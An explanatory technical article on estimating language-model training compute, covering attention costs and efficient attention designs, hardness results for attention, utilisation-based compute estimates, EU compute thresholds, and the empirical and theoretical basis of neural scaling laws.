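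Using sequences of 8,192 tokens instead of 131,072 in the main stage reduced attention compute from about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to 1.6 × 10²⁴. The entire main stage took only about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Training the last 800 billion tokens on long sequences added at most 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of attention, and less in practice because most of the stages used sequences shorter than 131,072 tokens.

Other developers follow the same pattern. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* puts the share of pretraining tokens in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer at over 95%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 65,536-token sequences for only the last 50 billion of about 6.1 trillion tokens. Long windows also help little early in training, because a bigger window filled with short documents mostly contains more unrelated text. Beam is a partial exception. Reflection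 AI used 16,384-token windows throughout pretraining and extended the context to a million tokens only afterwards. The longer windows were practical partly because most of Beam's layers do not use full attention.

### Cheaper kinds of attention

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the last w tokens. When the sequence length T is well above w, attention in that layer takes 12wd training FLOPs per token, so the total for a sequence grows linearly with T. Information from further back can reach a token only through several layers, so developers usually keep full attention in some layers.

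Beam has 52 layers, with five 512-token sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer. If every layer had full attention, attention at 16,384 tokens, counted causally, would add about 22% to the FLOPs of the model's 23.4 billion active parameters. With Beam's mix of layers, it adds about 5%, before any reduction from separating documents. At a million tokens, the mix cuts attention from about 14 times the weight FLOPs to about 2.3 times. It can't reduce attention FLOPs by more than a factor of six, because one layer in six still has full attention, whose FLOPs per token grow with T.

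The effect of sliding-window attention on quality is harder to establish. The *CWM* report compares three models of similar size on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. CWM and Google's Gemma 3 use sliding windows in most layers, while Alibaba's Qwen3 uses full attention in every layer.

| RULER score | CWM | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 84.3 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
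| 128,000 tokens | 69.7 | 66.0 | 85.6 |

The model with full attention did best at both lengths, by 16 points or more at the longer one. But the three models also differ in training data and post-training, so the gap does not measure the effect of the windows alone. CWM's developers consider their design a good trade-off between efficiency and performance.

**Sparse selection** limits each token's attention to a selected subset of earlier tokens. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small component called an indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention uses only the k tokens with the highest scores. DeepSeek set k to 2,048 in the 2025 model that introduced the method. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, the documentation for a FLOP calculator, counts T × k token pairs for a sequence of T tokens instead of the usual T²/2. At 131,072 tokens, this reduces the main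 attention's pair count 32-fold.

The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, so total attention FLOPs remain quadratic in sequence length, but with a smaller coefficient. With 64 index heads of 128 dimensions, DeepSeek's indexer needs about a fifth as many FLOPs per pair as the attention it supplements. The reduction in attention FLOPs therefore cannot exceed about fivefold at any sequence length, although the indexer can also run at lower numerical precision, which makes each operation faster. DeepSeek reported benchmark scores close to those of the model's full-attention predecessor. This is better evidence than the RULER comparison because the two models shared most of their training.

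**Linear attention** avoids comparing every pair of tokens. Each head keeps a fixed-size matrix instead of every key and value, updates it with each new token and reads from it with the query. The FLOPs per token no longer depend on T, so a sequence twice as long takes exactly twice the FLOPs. But the fixed-size matrix has to summarise all the earlier tokens, and the model may not be able to recover a particular one.

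Developers therefore combine linear layers with full ones. Kimi Linear, a 2025 design from the Chinese company Moonshot, has three linear layers for each full one. NVIDIA's documentation lists the same ratio for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. With one full layer in four, the part of the compute that depends on T falls to a quarter, about 1.5ℓTd with causal counting, and the linear layers add a constant. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear outscored a full-attention model trained with the same recipe, and that it generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context, mainly because it had fewer stored keys and values to read. The shared recipe makes this the cleanest of these comparisons, though Moonshot was testing its own design.

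| Attention in each layer | Training FLOPs per token and layer | Cost of a whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Full, causal | 6Td | quadratic |
| Sliding window of w tokens | 12wd | linear |
| Best k tokens, with an indexer | 12kd plus a smaller term in T | quadratic, smaller coefficient |
| Linear | constant | linear |
| One full layer in four, the rest linear | 1.5Td plus a constant, on average | quadratic, a quarter of the coefficient |

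An estimate of C for a 2026 model therefore needs the attention type of every layer, as well as ℓ, T and d.

### Is quadratic time necessary?

All these designs compute something different from standard attention. Theorists have studied whether an algorithm could produce the standard output, or a close approximation, in truly subquadratic time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than T^(2−ε) for some fixed ε above zero. Reducing the number of steps by a constant factor, such as two or six, does not meet this definition.

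Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde showed in 2022 that, if a well-known conjecture is true, neither exact nor approximate attention can in general be computed in subquadratic time. In 2023 Alman and Song showed more precisely when a subquadratic method is possible, under the same assumption. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*. For heads whose size grows in proportion to log T, a subquadratic method exists if the entries of the queries, keys and values stay well below √(log T), but not otherwise. Small entries make the scores similar and the softmax weights nearly equal, so a simple polynomial can replace the exponential function. When the entries are large, a token can put almost all its weight on a single key, and finding that key requires a nearest-neighbour search among T vectors.

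Gupta and colleagues also found a subquadratic algorithm for heads of fixed size h, whatever the size of the entries, but its exponent is about 2 − 1/h. For the common head size of 128, that would reduce the running time at a million tokens by a factor of only 1.1, before counting the algorithm's additional logarithmic factors. A substantial improvement is unlikely, because they proved under the same conjecture that near-quadratic time is necessary even for head sizes that grow extremely slowly with T.

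That conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), is false. It concerned k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have k variables each. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under SETH, for any ε above zero there is a k for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that beats this limit for every fixed k, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) separately refutes the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is enough to refute SETH too.

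The theorems about attention have the form "if SETH is true, attention needs near-quadratic time". They remain valid as implications, but they no longer give any reason to believe the conclusion, though it may still be true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, makes this point about the consequences of SETH in general.

A weaker assumption, the orthogonal vectors conjecture, can replace SETH. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide whether a collection of n vectors of zeros and ones contains two whose dot product is zero. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states a version of the conjecture in which, for every ε above zero, there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps when the vectors have c log n entries.

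SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, so refuting the conjecture would also refute SETH, as Williams notes in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds*. Nobody has shown that the conjecture implies SETH. The attention proofs also hold under the conjecture because they rely on the orthogonal vectors problem being hard. Keles and colleagues start from that problem directly, while Alman and Song start from approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is hard if orthogonal vectors is. Alman and Yu (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, use similar assumptions to show more broadly that no subquadratic model of any design can reliably find the most similar pair in a large set of documents, a task that a transformer can perform.

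The bounds therefore still hold under the orthogonal vectors conjecture, but the conjecture is now less secure because SETH was a major reason to believe it. The main remaining support is that researchers have tried for years to find a truly subquadratic algorithm and failed. Attempts to find a fast enough algorithm for k-SAT had also failed for years until October 2026.

The refutation does not provide a faster way to compute attention, because the proofs turn a fast attention algorithm into a fast k-SAT algorithm, not the reverse. The new k-SAT algorithm is not practical either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. For now, developers who want attention to use fewer than 6ℓTd FLOPs per token have to change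 what the model computes.

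## Adding up the compute of a real training run

The formulas so far estimate a run's compute from the model's dimensions and the number of training tokens. The hardware gives another estimate:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved. This formula is useful when a developer keeps the model's dimensions secret but outsiders have some idea of how many chips it used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use either method to work out whether the EU's compute thresholds apply to them.

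### Llama 3 405B from its GPU-hours

Meta reports that Llama 3 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta used. At full speed, the chips could have performed:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOPs

The model's dimensions gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so the implied utilisation is 35%.

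*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a higher utilization, 41% on 16,384 chips in the main configuration. Lost time reduces the utilization over a whole run. In one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta still kept effective training time above 90%. At 90%, the 41% utilization falls to about 37% once lost time is counted.

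The rest may come from attention, which 6ND leaves out. NVIDIA's benchmark gives a figure of 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for one sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is about 9% more than the weights alone require, and the excess is close to the full attention count. At that rate the run took 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which implies 38% utilisation. If Meta counted attention in a similar way, its numbers agree to within a few per cent.

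### Model FLOPs utilisation

Meta's 41% is a model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the usual definition:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOPs per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

MFU is calculated using FLOPs per token, which come from counting operations on paper rather than measuring them. Multiplying GPU-hours by peak speed and MFU therefore returns a total based on that same count. The agreement above shows that Meta's token count, GPU-hours and reported speed are consistent, but an error in the 6N rule would cancel out. Checking the count requires a measurement from inside the chips.

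*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training program that reported 26% utilisation while the chips' own counters showed 34%. The chips were running a forward pass twice, and the program's formula had left out the second run. Including it raised the reported figure to 33%.

The repeated pass is the recomputation that the Megatron-LM formula includes. It reduces the memory needed for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a classic layer with *a* attention heads stores *Td* × (34 + 5*aT*/*d*) bytes for each sequence. For the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, 25 heads and a context of 1,024 tokens, the total is about 9 GB per sequence, three times the size of the model's weights in 16-bit format. Real batches contain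 many sequences, and the memory grows in proportion to their number.

With full recomputation, the software keeps only each layer's input, and computation with the weights takes 8N FLOPs per token instead of 6N. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU), unlike MFU, counts the repeated operations, so it is about a third higher than MFU with full recomputation. The corrected figure of 33% is an HFU by this definition.

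Korthikanti and colleagues trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips. With full recomputation, MFU was 42.1%, which corresponds to an HFU of about 56%. They then recomputed only the inner steps of attention, which take up much of the memory but few of the FLOPs, and split more of the remaining activations among the chips. MFU rose to 54.2% and training ran 29% faster. HFU would have shown almost no improvement, because the chips had been about as busy before, but more of their work had been repeated.

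| Run | Chip | MFU | Speed per chip (10¹² FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korthikanti, 530 billion parameters | A100 | 54% | 169 |
| Llama 3 405B, 8,192 chips | H100 | 43% | 430 |
| Llama 3 405B, 16,384 chips | H100 | 41% | 400 |
| Llama 3 405B, 131,072-token sequences | H100 | 38% | 380 |
| Beam, pretraining | B300 | 21% | 473 |
| Beam, 32,000-token sequences | B300 | 14% | 308 |

Reflection AI left attention out of its MFU figures for Beam, but this lowers the pretraining figure only slightly because attention took about 2% of the FLOPs. Warm-up after restarts reduced the average over all pretraining steps from 21% to 18%. Beam's chips still ran faster than Meta's in absolute terms, because the B300's peak is more than twice the H100's. A low MFU can mean that a chip's arithmetic units are too fast for its memory and network to keep them supplied with data.

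An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation for Beam would overestimate its compute about twofold. The European Commission's worked examples assume 50%. In one, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours, which the Commission estimates at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Under the 6ND rule, the model would have needed 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, seven times as many as Llama 3 405B. More likely, the real utilisation was far below 50% or the hours included other work.

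### Lower precision

The H100's peak doubles to 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit format, and newer chips also support even faster 4-bit formats. Using fewer bits leaves the operation count unchanged but makes rounding coarser, because a 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Developers usually keep the calculations most sensitive to rounding in a more precise format. Two runs with the same C can therefore differ twofold in chip time, and the faster one may end with a slightly higher loss.

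Low precision also makes MFU figures harder to compare. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* divides by the peak for the precision the run used, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* always divides by the BF16 peak. An H100 running at 800 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP8 has an MFU of 40% by the first convention and 81% by the second. An estimate of compute from GPU-hours will be off by a factor of two if it combines the MFU from one convention with the peak from the other.

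### What 6ND misses

Using total instead of active parameters for N overestimates the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model, by a factor of 3.6 for the earlier example layer with eight experts.

Reinforcement learning can cause the opposite error. In this stage the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or 2N FLOPs, and using a token in an update takes another 6N.

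Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 10 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. That is 100 million tokens in one training step. Some methods update the model on every attempt, while others discard most of them. Leaving out attention and the cost of scoring, the FLOPs are:

| | Update on every attempt | Update on one attempt in five |
|---|---|---|
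| Generating answers | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Updating the model | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| **One step** | **8 × 10¹⁹** | **3.2 × 10¹⁹** |
| 1,000 steps | 8 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²² |

Counting only 6N FLOPs for each token used in an update would miss a quarter of the total in the first case and 62.5% in the second. Pretraining the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so the 1,000 steps would add only 1.3% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. To match the pretraining compute, the model would have to generate 7.5 trillion tokens and be updated on all of them. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model over each answer to keep the new version from drifting too far, which adds another 2N FLOPs per token.

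Generation's share of chip time can be very different from its share of FLOPs, because the model has to generate its tokens one after another, which keeps utilisation low. If generation ran at 5% of peak and updates at 40% (again invented figures), generation would take a quarter of the FLOPs in the first case but nearly three quarters of the time. A hardware estimate that assumed one utilisation for the whole run would then be badly wrong.

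A fit of pretraining loss against C should exclude the compute used for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning does not affect that loss, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. An estimate of the total compute used to train the finished model should include it.

Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, also takes compute that is easy to overlook. For part of Llama 3's post-training data, Meta generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a scoring model ranked highest. If the answers are equally long and the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, generating them takes 20N to 60N FLOPs per token kept, while training on that token once takes 6N.

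Developers also use compute on work that never reaches the final model. If a run fails a third of the way through and restarts from the beginning, C for the finished model is unchanged, but the developer has used a third more compute. Small experiments can add little to the total. Meta's scaling-law runs for Llama 3 used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs each, so even a hundred at the upper limit would have added less than 3% to the main run's compute. But those were only one kind of experiment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). These company totals are much larger than the compute for any single run and cannot be used as its C.

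### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. That is 13 times the compute of Llama 3 405B. At Meta's rate of FLOPs per GPU-hour, the Grok 4 run would take 200,000 H100s about 85 days. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOPs was Grok-3, released in February 2025.

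Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Extending that trend from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs for the largest run by December 2026. No public estimate for a particular model is that high.

Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates. If an outsider knows only that a run had 20–40% utilisation, lasted two to four months and used 8-bit or 16-bit precision, their highest estimate will be eight times their lowest, even if they know the exact number of chips. When developers disclose too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI also infers compute from benchmark scores. This method assumes that models with similar scores needed similar amounts of compute, so it will overestimate the compute used by a developer with unusually efficient methods.

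Anthropic may be such a developer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, some considerably less, and that these include models that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN adds that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable and probably Opus 5.5, could still exceed 10²⁶, since the claim covers only "most" models.

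A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's statement is better evidence about Claude because he has access to the real numbers, but he gave no figure for any one model and did not cover other companies. Both men could be right if they had different models in mind. When the training compute of a 2026 frontier model is undisclosed, an uncertainty of a factor of ten is realistic.

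### Legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act makes such estimates legally important. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOPs and can generate text, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOPs, the law presumes a systemic risk, which brings further duties. The European Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30% and counts operations at every precision equally. For the systemic-risk test, developers must include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples. They may leave out recomputation, evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of reward models and of any larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from. The guidelines allow 6ND for dense models with far more parameters than a twelfth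 of the context length, which every large language model has. This looks like a slip, because Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 condition concerns the model's width. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, as of April, the Commission had not committed to updating the 10²⁵ threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. In the United States, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, because the higher threshold can miss capable models. Sacks objects that the lower one would burden smaller companies.

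## How loss falls with parameters, data and compute

A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance, but has to infer its loss from the losses of earlier models. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) gave the first broad evidence that this could work. The Baidu team used about 50 years of GPU time to train models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of each dataset. In every domain, the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The measured exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, with language models at the low end, whereas most theory had predicted 0.5 or 1.

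Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together. With the data fixed, larger models reduced the error by less and less, until it levelled off at a value that depended on the data. The error levelled off in the same way when they added data and kept the model fixed. They described both effects with a sum of two power laws and a constant. They fitted this sum to small models trained on part of the data, and it predicted the errors of models with 16 times the parameters and 8 times the data to within about 5%.

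### The OpenAI fits of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues moved to transformers and much larger models. They trained on WebText2, which contains about 23 billion tokens from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A standard run made 250,000 updates on batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, so it went through the dataset almost six times.

Kaplan et al. (2020) fitted separate laws for how loss falls with parameters, data and compute. For parameters, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For data, they trained a model with about 700 million parameters on subsets of different sizes, stopping each run when its test loss stopped improving. For compute, they used the model size that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget.

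| Quantity increased | Fitted law for the loss | Effect of doubling | Effect of a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, without embeddings | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | −5% | −16% | 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | −6% | −20% | 1,500-fold |
| Compute in PF-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | −3% | −11% | 1,000,000-fold |

The first law gives a loss of 4.0 for a model with a million parameters and 2.3 for one with 1.5 billion. In the third law, C is an estimate of the compute each run would have needed with much smaller batches, which waste less of it. Without this adjustment, the exponent was 0.057.

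Compute has the smallest exponent because it is proportional to the product of parameters, batch size and number of updates, all of which have to increase to lower the loss. By the paper's other fits, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters, 27 times the batch size and 2.5 times the updates. Compute therefore rises about 600,000-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.052.

The three laws cannot all hold indefinitely. At around 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens, the compute law starts to predict a lower loss than the data law allows for that many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that the loss at this crossing, about 1.7 per token, might be the entropy of text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. They warned that the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Llama 3 405B has since used about 44 times the compute at their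 estimated crossing. The crossing is weak evidence about the entropy of text because it depended on their advice to increase data only slowly as compute grows, which the Chinchilla paper overturned in 2022.

### The two-term formula

Most later work uses the form that Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed and the Chinchilla paper applied to large language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the irreducible loss, as in the single power law.
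- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. A sets its size and α how fast it shrinks.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having seen only D tokens, with B and β playing the same roles.

A small fit from biology shows how the terms interact. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, converted the gene activity of individual cells into tokens and trained transformers to predict the next one. From 22 combinations of model size and data they obtained E = 2.90, A = 2.05 × 10⁴, α = 0.81, B = 4.28 × 10³ and β = 0.57, with D counted in cells. These constants give the following losses at the corners of their grid:

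| Model and data | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 million parameters, 38 million cells | 0.23 | 0.20 | 3.33 |
| 83.9 million parameters, 38 million cells | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.11 |
| 1.31 million parameters, 362 million cells | 0.23 | 0.06 | 3.18 |
| 83.9 million parameters, 362 million cells | 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.96 |

In the second row, even an infinitely large model could lower the loss by only another 0.01, because nearly all the remaining excess comes from the shortage of data. A researcher who had varied only the model size might have concluded that scaling had stopped working. Sharipov and colleagues think several single-cell studies made the opposite mistake by adding data to models too small to benefit from it. The formula Sharipov and colleagues fitted predicted the losses of four held-out runs to within 0.5%.

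### The floor and the bent line

The floor makes the log-log plot of the loss flatten to the right. Differentiating L = E + A/X^α gives its slope at any point:

slope = −α × (L − E)/L

The apparent exponent is therefore α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. In the earlier example with α = 0.3 and E = 1.5, the slope is −0.12 at a billion parameters and −0.02 at a trillion. Fitting a straight line to such a curve gives an exponent well below the true α. This is one reason Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 is so much smaller than the values of 0.3 or more that fits with a floor often give, and why the two kinds of exponent are not directly comparable.

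The loss floor E is hard to estimate because a slightly lower floor with a slightly smaller exponent gives almost the same curve over the measured range. Suppose the true law is the one in the example, and a researcher has measured models with 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ parameters.

| Parameters | E = 1.5, α = 0.30 | E = 1.4, α = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| 10⁹ | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| 10¹⁰ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
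| 10¹³ | 1.56 | 1.49 |

The two curves differ by at most 0.02 in the measured range, about as much as Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to vary between runs that differed only in their random initialization. But at 10¹³ parameters, the second curve is already below the limit that the first approaches.

The loss floor E depends on more than the text. A short context raises it because the model cannot use earlier passages to predict the next token. Hestness and colleagues say mislabelled examples also contribute to it. They found a floor only in toy problems, because none of their real applications came close to one.

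### Comparing losses across tokenisers and test sets

Bits per byte makes losses comparable between tokenisers on the same text. It is the loss per token divided by ln 2 (about 0.693), which converts the loss to bits, and then by the average number of bytes in a token. In WebText2 a token has 4.3 characters on average, and most English characters take one byte. A loss of 2.3 per token is therefore 3.32 bits per token, or about 0.77 bits per byte. A model that predicted the text equally well with a tokeniser averaging 3.5 characters per token would also have a loss of 0.77 bits per byte. Its loss per token would be 1.87, which is 19% lower only because its tokens are shorter.

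Changing the unit of loss multiplies E, A and B by the same factor and does not change α and β. Training with a different tokeniser can change the exponents too, because the model has a different learning problem. On the same text, Hestness and colleagues measured a data exponent of 0.066 for models that predicted words and 0.094 for models that predicted characters.

Losses on different test sets are not comparable, even in bits per byte. Kaplan and colleagues tested models trained on WebText2 on books, Wikipedia and general web pages. The losses on these texts fell in parallel with the WebText2 loss, with a gap that grew only very slowly. A trend measured on one kind of text can therefore carry over to another, even though the loss values do not.

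### Different data, different exponents

| Data | α (parameters) | β (data) |
|---|---|---|
| English words | – | 0.07 |
| German–English translation | – | 0.13 |
| Speech | – | 0.30 |
| Photographs | – | 0.35 |
| Particle jets, JetClass simulations | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Particle jets, ATLAS experiment | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Gene activity in single cells | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The first four rows are from Hestness and colleagues (2017), who fitted no floor, so these rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. The two rows on jets (sprays of particles from high-energy collisions) come from earlier studies cited in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues, 2026). Both studies trained models to classify jets and used the same formula, yet one data exponent is three times the other. Some of the spread comes from the choice of equation, training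 set-up and fitting method, which can all change the result, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out in *(Mis)Fitting*.

Uslu and colleagues held much more constant in their own experiment. They pretrained the same transformers on the same number of simulated jets, changing only the mix, and then trained them all on one classification task. With no pretraining, or with only ordinary quark and gluon jets, the best model size grew roughly as C^0.52, where C is the compute budget. When they added jets from hypothetical heavy particles to the pretraining mix, it grew as C^0.22. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 3.3 times as large in the first case and 1.7 times as large in the second. The added jets were both more varied and more like those in the final task, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

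Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found a similar dependence in language. They generated training text with progressively simpler models, from four-layer transformers down to a table of how likely each token is to follow another. The exponents moved steadily in one direction as the text became simpler.

### Why power laws?

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. Researchers have since proposed several explanations.

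One explanation is geometric. A picture or a passage of text is a long list of numbers, but real examples may vary in only d independent ways, where d is the dimension of the data manifold. Suppose a model with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into about N regions and fit a straight-line approximation in each. The width of the regions then shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line approximation falls as the square of the width, and the excess loss as the square of the error, so α = 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan, who proposed this in 2020, confirmed it in small networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could control d. Text is a much harder test because its dimension is unknown. An exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions and one of 0.35 about 11, so the implied dimension depends heavily on whether the fit included a floor.

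Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. If the k-th most common skill comes up with frequency proportional to 1/k^a, with a above 1, then after the model has learned n skills, the remaining loss comes from all the rarer ones and is proportional to 1/n^(a−1). With a = 1.5, learning four times as many skills halves the remaining loss. The overall loss curve can be smooth even if the model learns each skill abruptly. Other researchers have proved versions of this for simplified tasks, but there is no agreed way to list the skills in real language and count how often each comes up.

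The third explanation is superposition, the overlap between a model's internal vectors. GPT-2 has to represent 50,257 tokens, and many more concepts, in vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the vectors for different things must overlap. When a great many vectors are spread as evenly as possible through m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. If this overlap causes most of the reducible loss, doubling the model's width, m, halves that loss. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this in a toy network that had to store up to 10,240 features. When the network stored all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for several different patterns of feature frequency. When it stored only the common ones, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, as the skills theory predicts.

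They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m, and the reducible loss fell as 1/m^0.91. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88. This is good evidence that superposition matters, but it may not be the only cause, because the wider models were generally deeper too and the fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* accounts for depth with another loss term that shrinks as 1/ℓ, because the layers mostly average out one another's errors.

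Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two measurements of the text. Given n earlier tokens, the excess uncertainty about the next token falls as 1/n^γ, and the correlation between two tokens n positions apart falls as 1/n^δ. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D, so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which 1/n^δ equals 1/√D. That distance grows as D^(1/(2δ)). If the model quickly learns to use all the context within that distance, the excess loss falls as D^(−γ/(2δ)).

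For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, γ is 0.325 and δ is 0.88. Doubling the data therefore lets a model use about 48% more preceding text, and the predicted exponent is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or 0.185. The predicted exponent for Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style transformers on these texts, and the measured loss curves agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. No other theory here has predicted a language exponent from separate measurements and then passed such a test. But the correlations that mattered spanned only a few dozen tokens, and it is unknown whether the result holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens.

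The theory also implies that architectures able to learn quickly within that distance share an exponent and differ only in their coefficients. Hestness and colleagues saw this pattern in 2017 with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had nearly the same slope on the same text. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) examines what determines the coefficients if the exponents are fixed.

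However, power-law patterns in the data cannot be the only source of scaling laws. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on random walks, which move between neighbouring points of a network, with each step depending only on the current point. The loss still followed a power law, even though the correlations in these sequences do not. This is evidence against skill frequencies or long-range correlations being necessary for scaling laws, although they may still determine the exponents for real text.

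## How to divide a compute budget between model size and data

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOPs, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can make the model larger only by training it on fewer tokens. With 10²⁴ FLOPs, for example, a model with a billion parameters could train on 167 trillion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters on only 167 billion. The compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest loss for the budget, lies between these two, because the first model is too small to make good use of so much text and the second is trained on too little text for its size.

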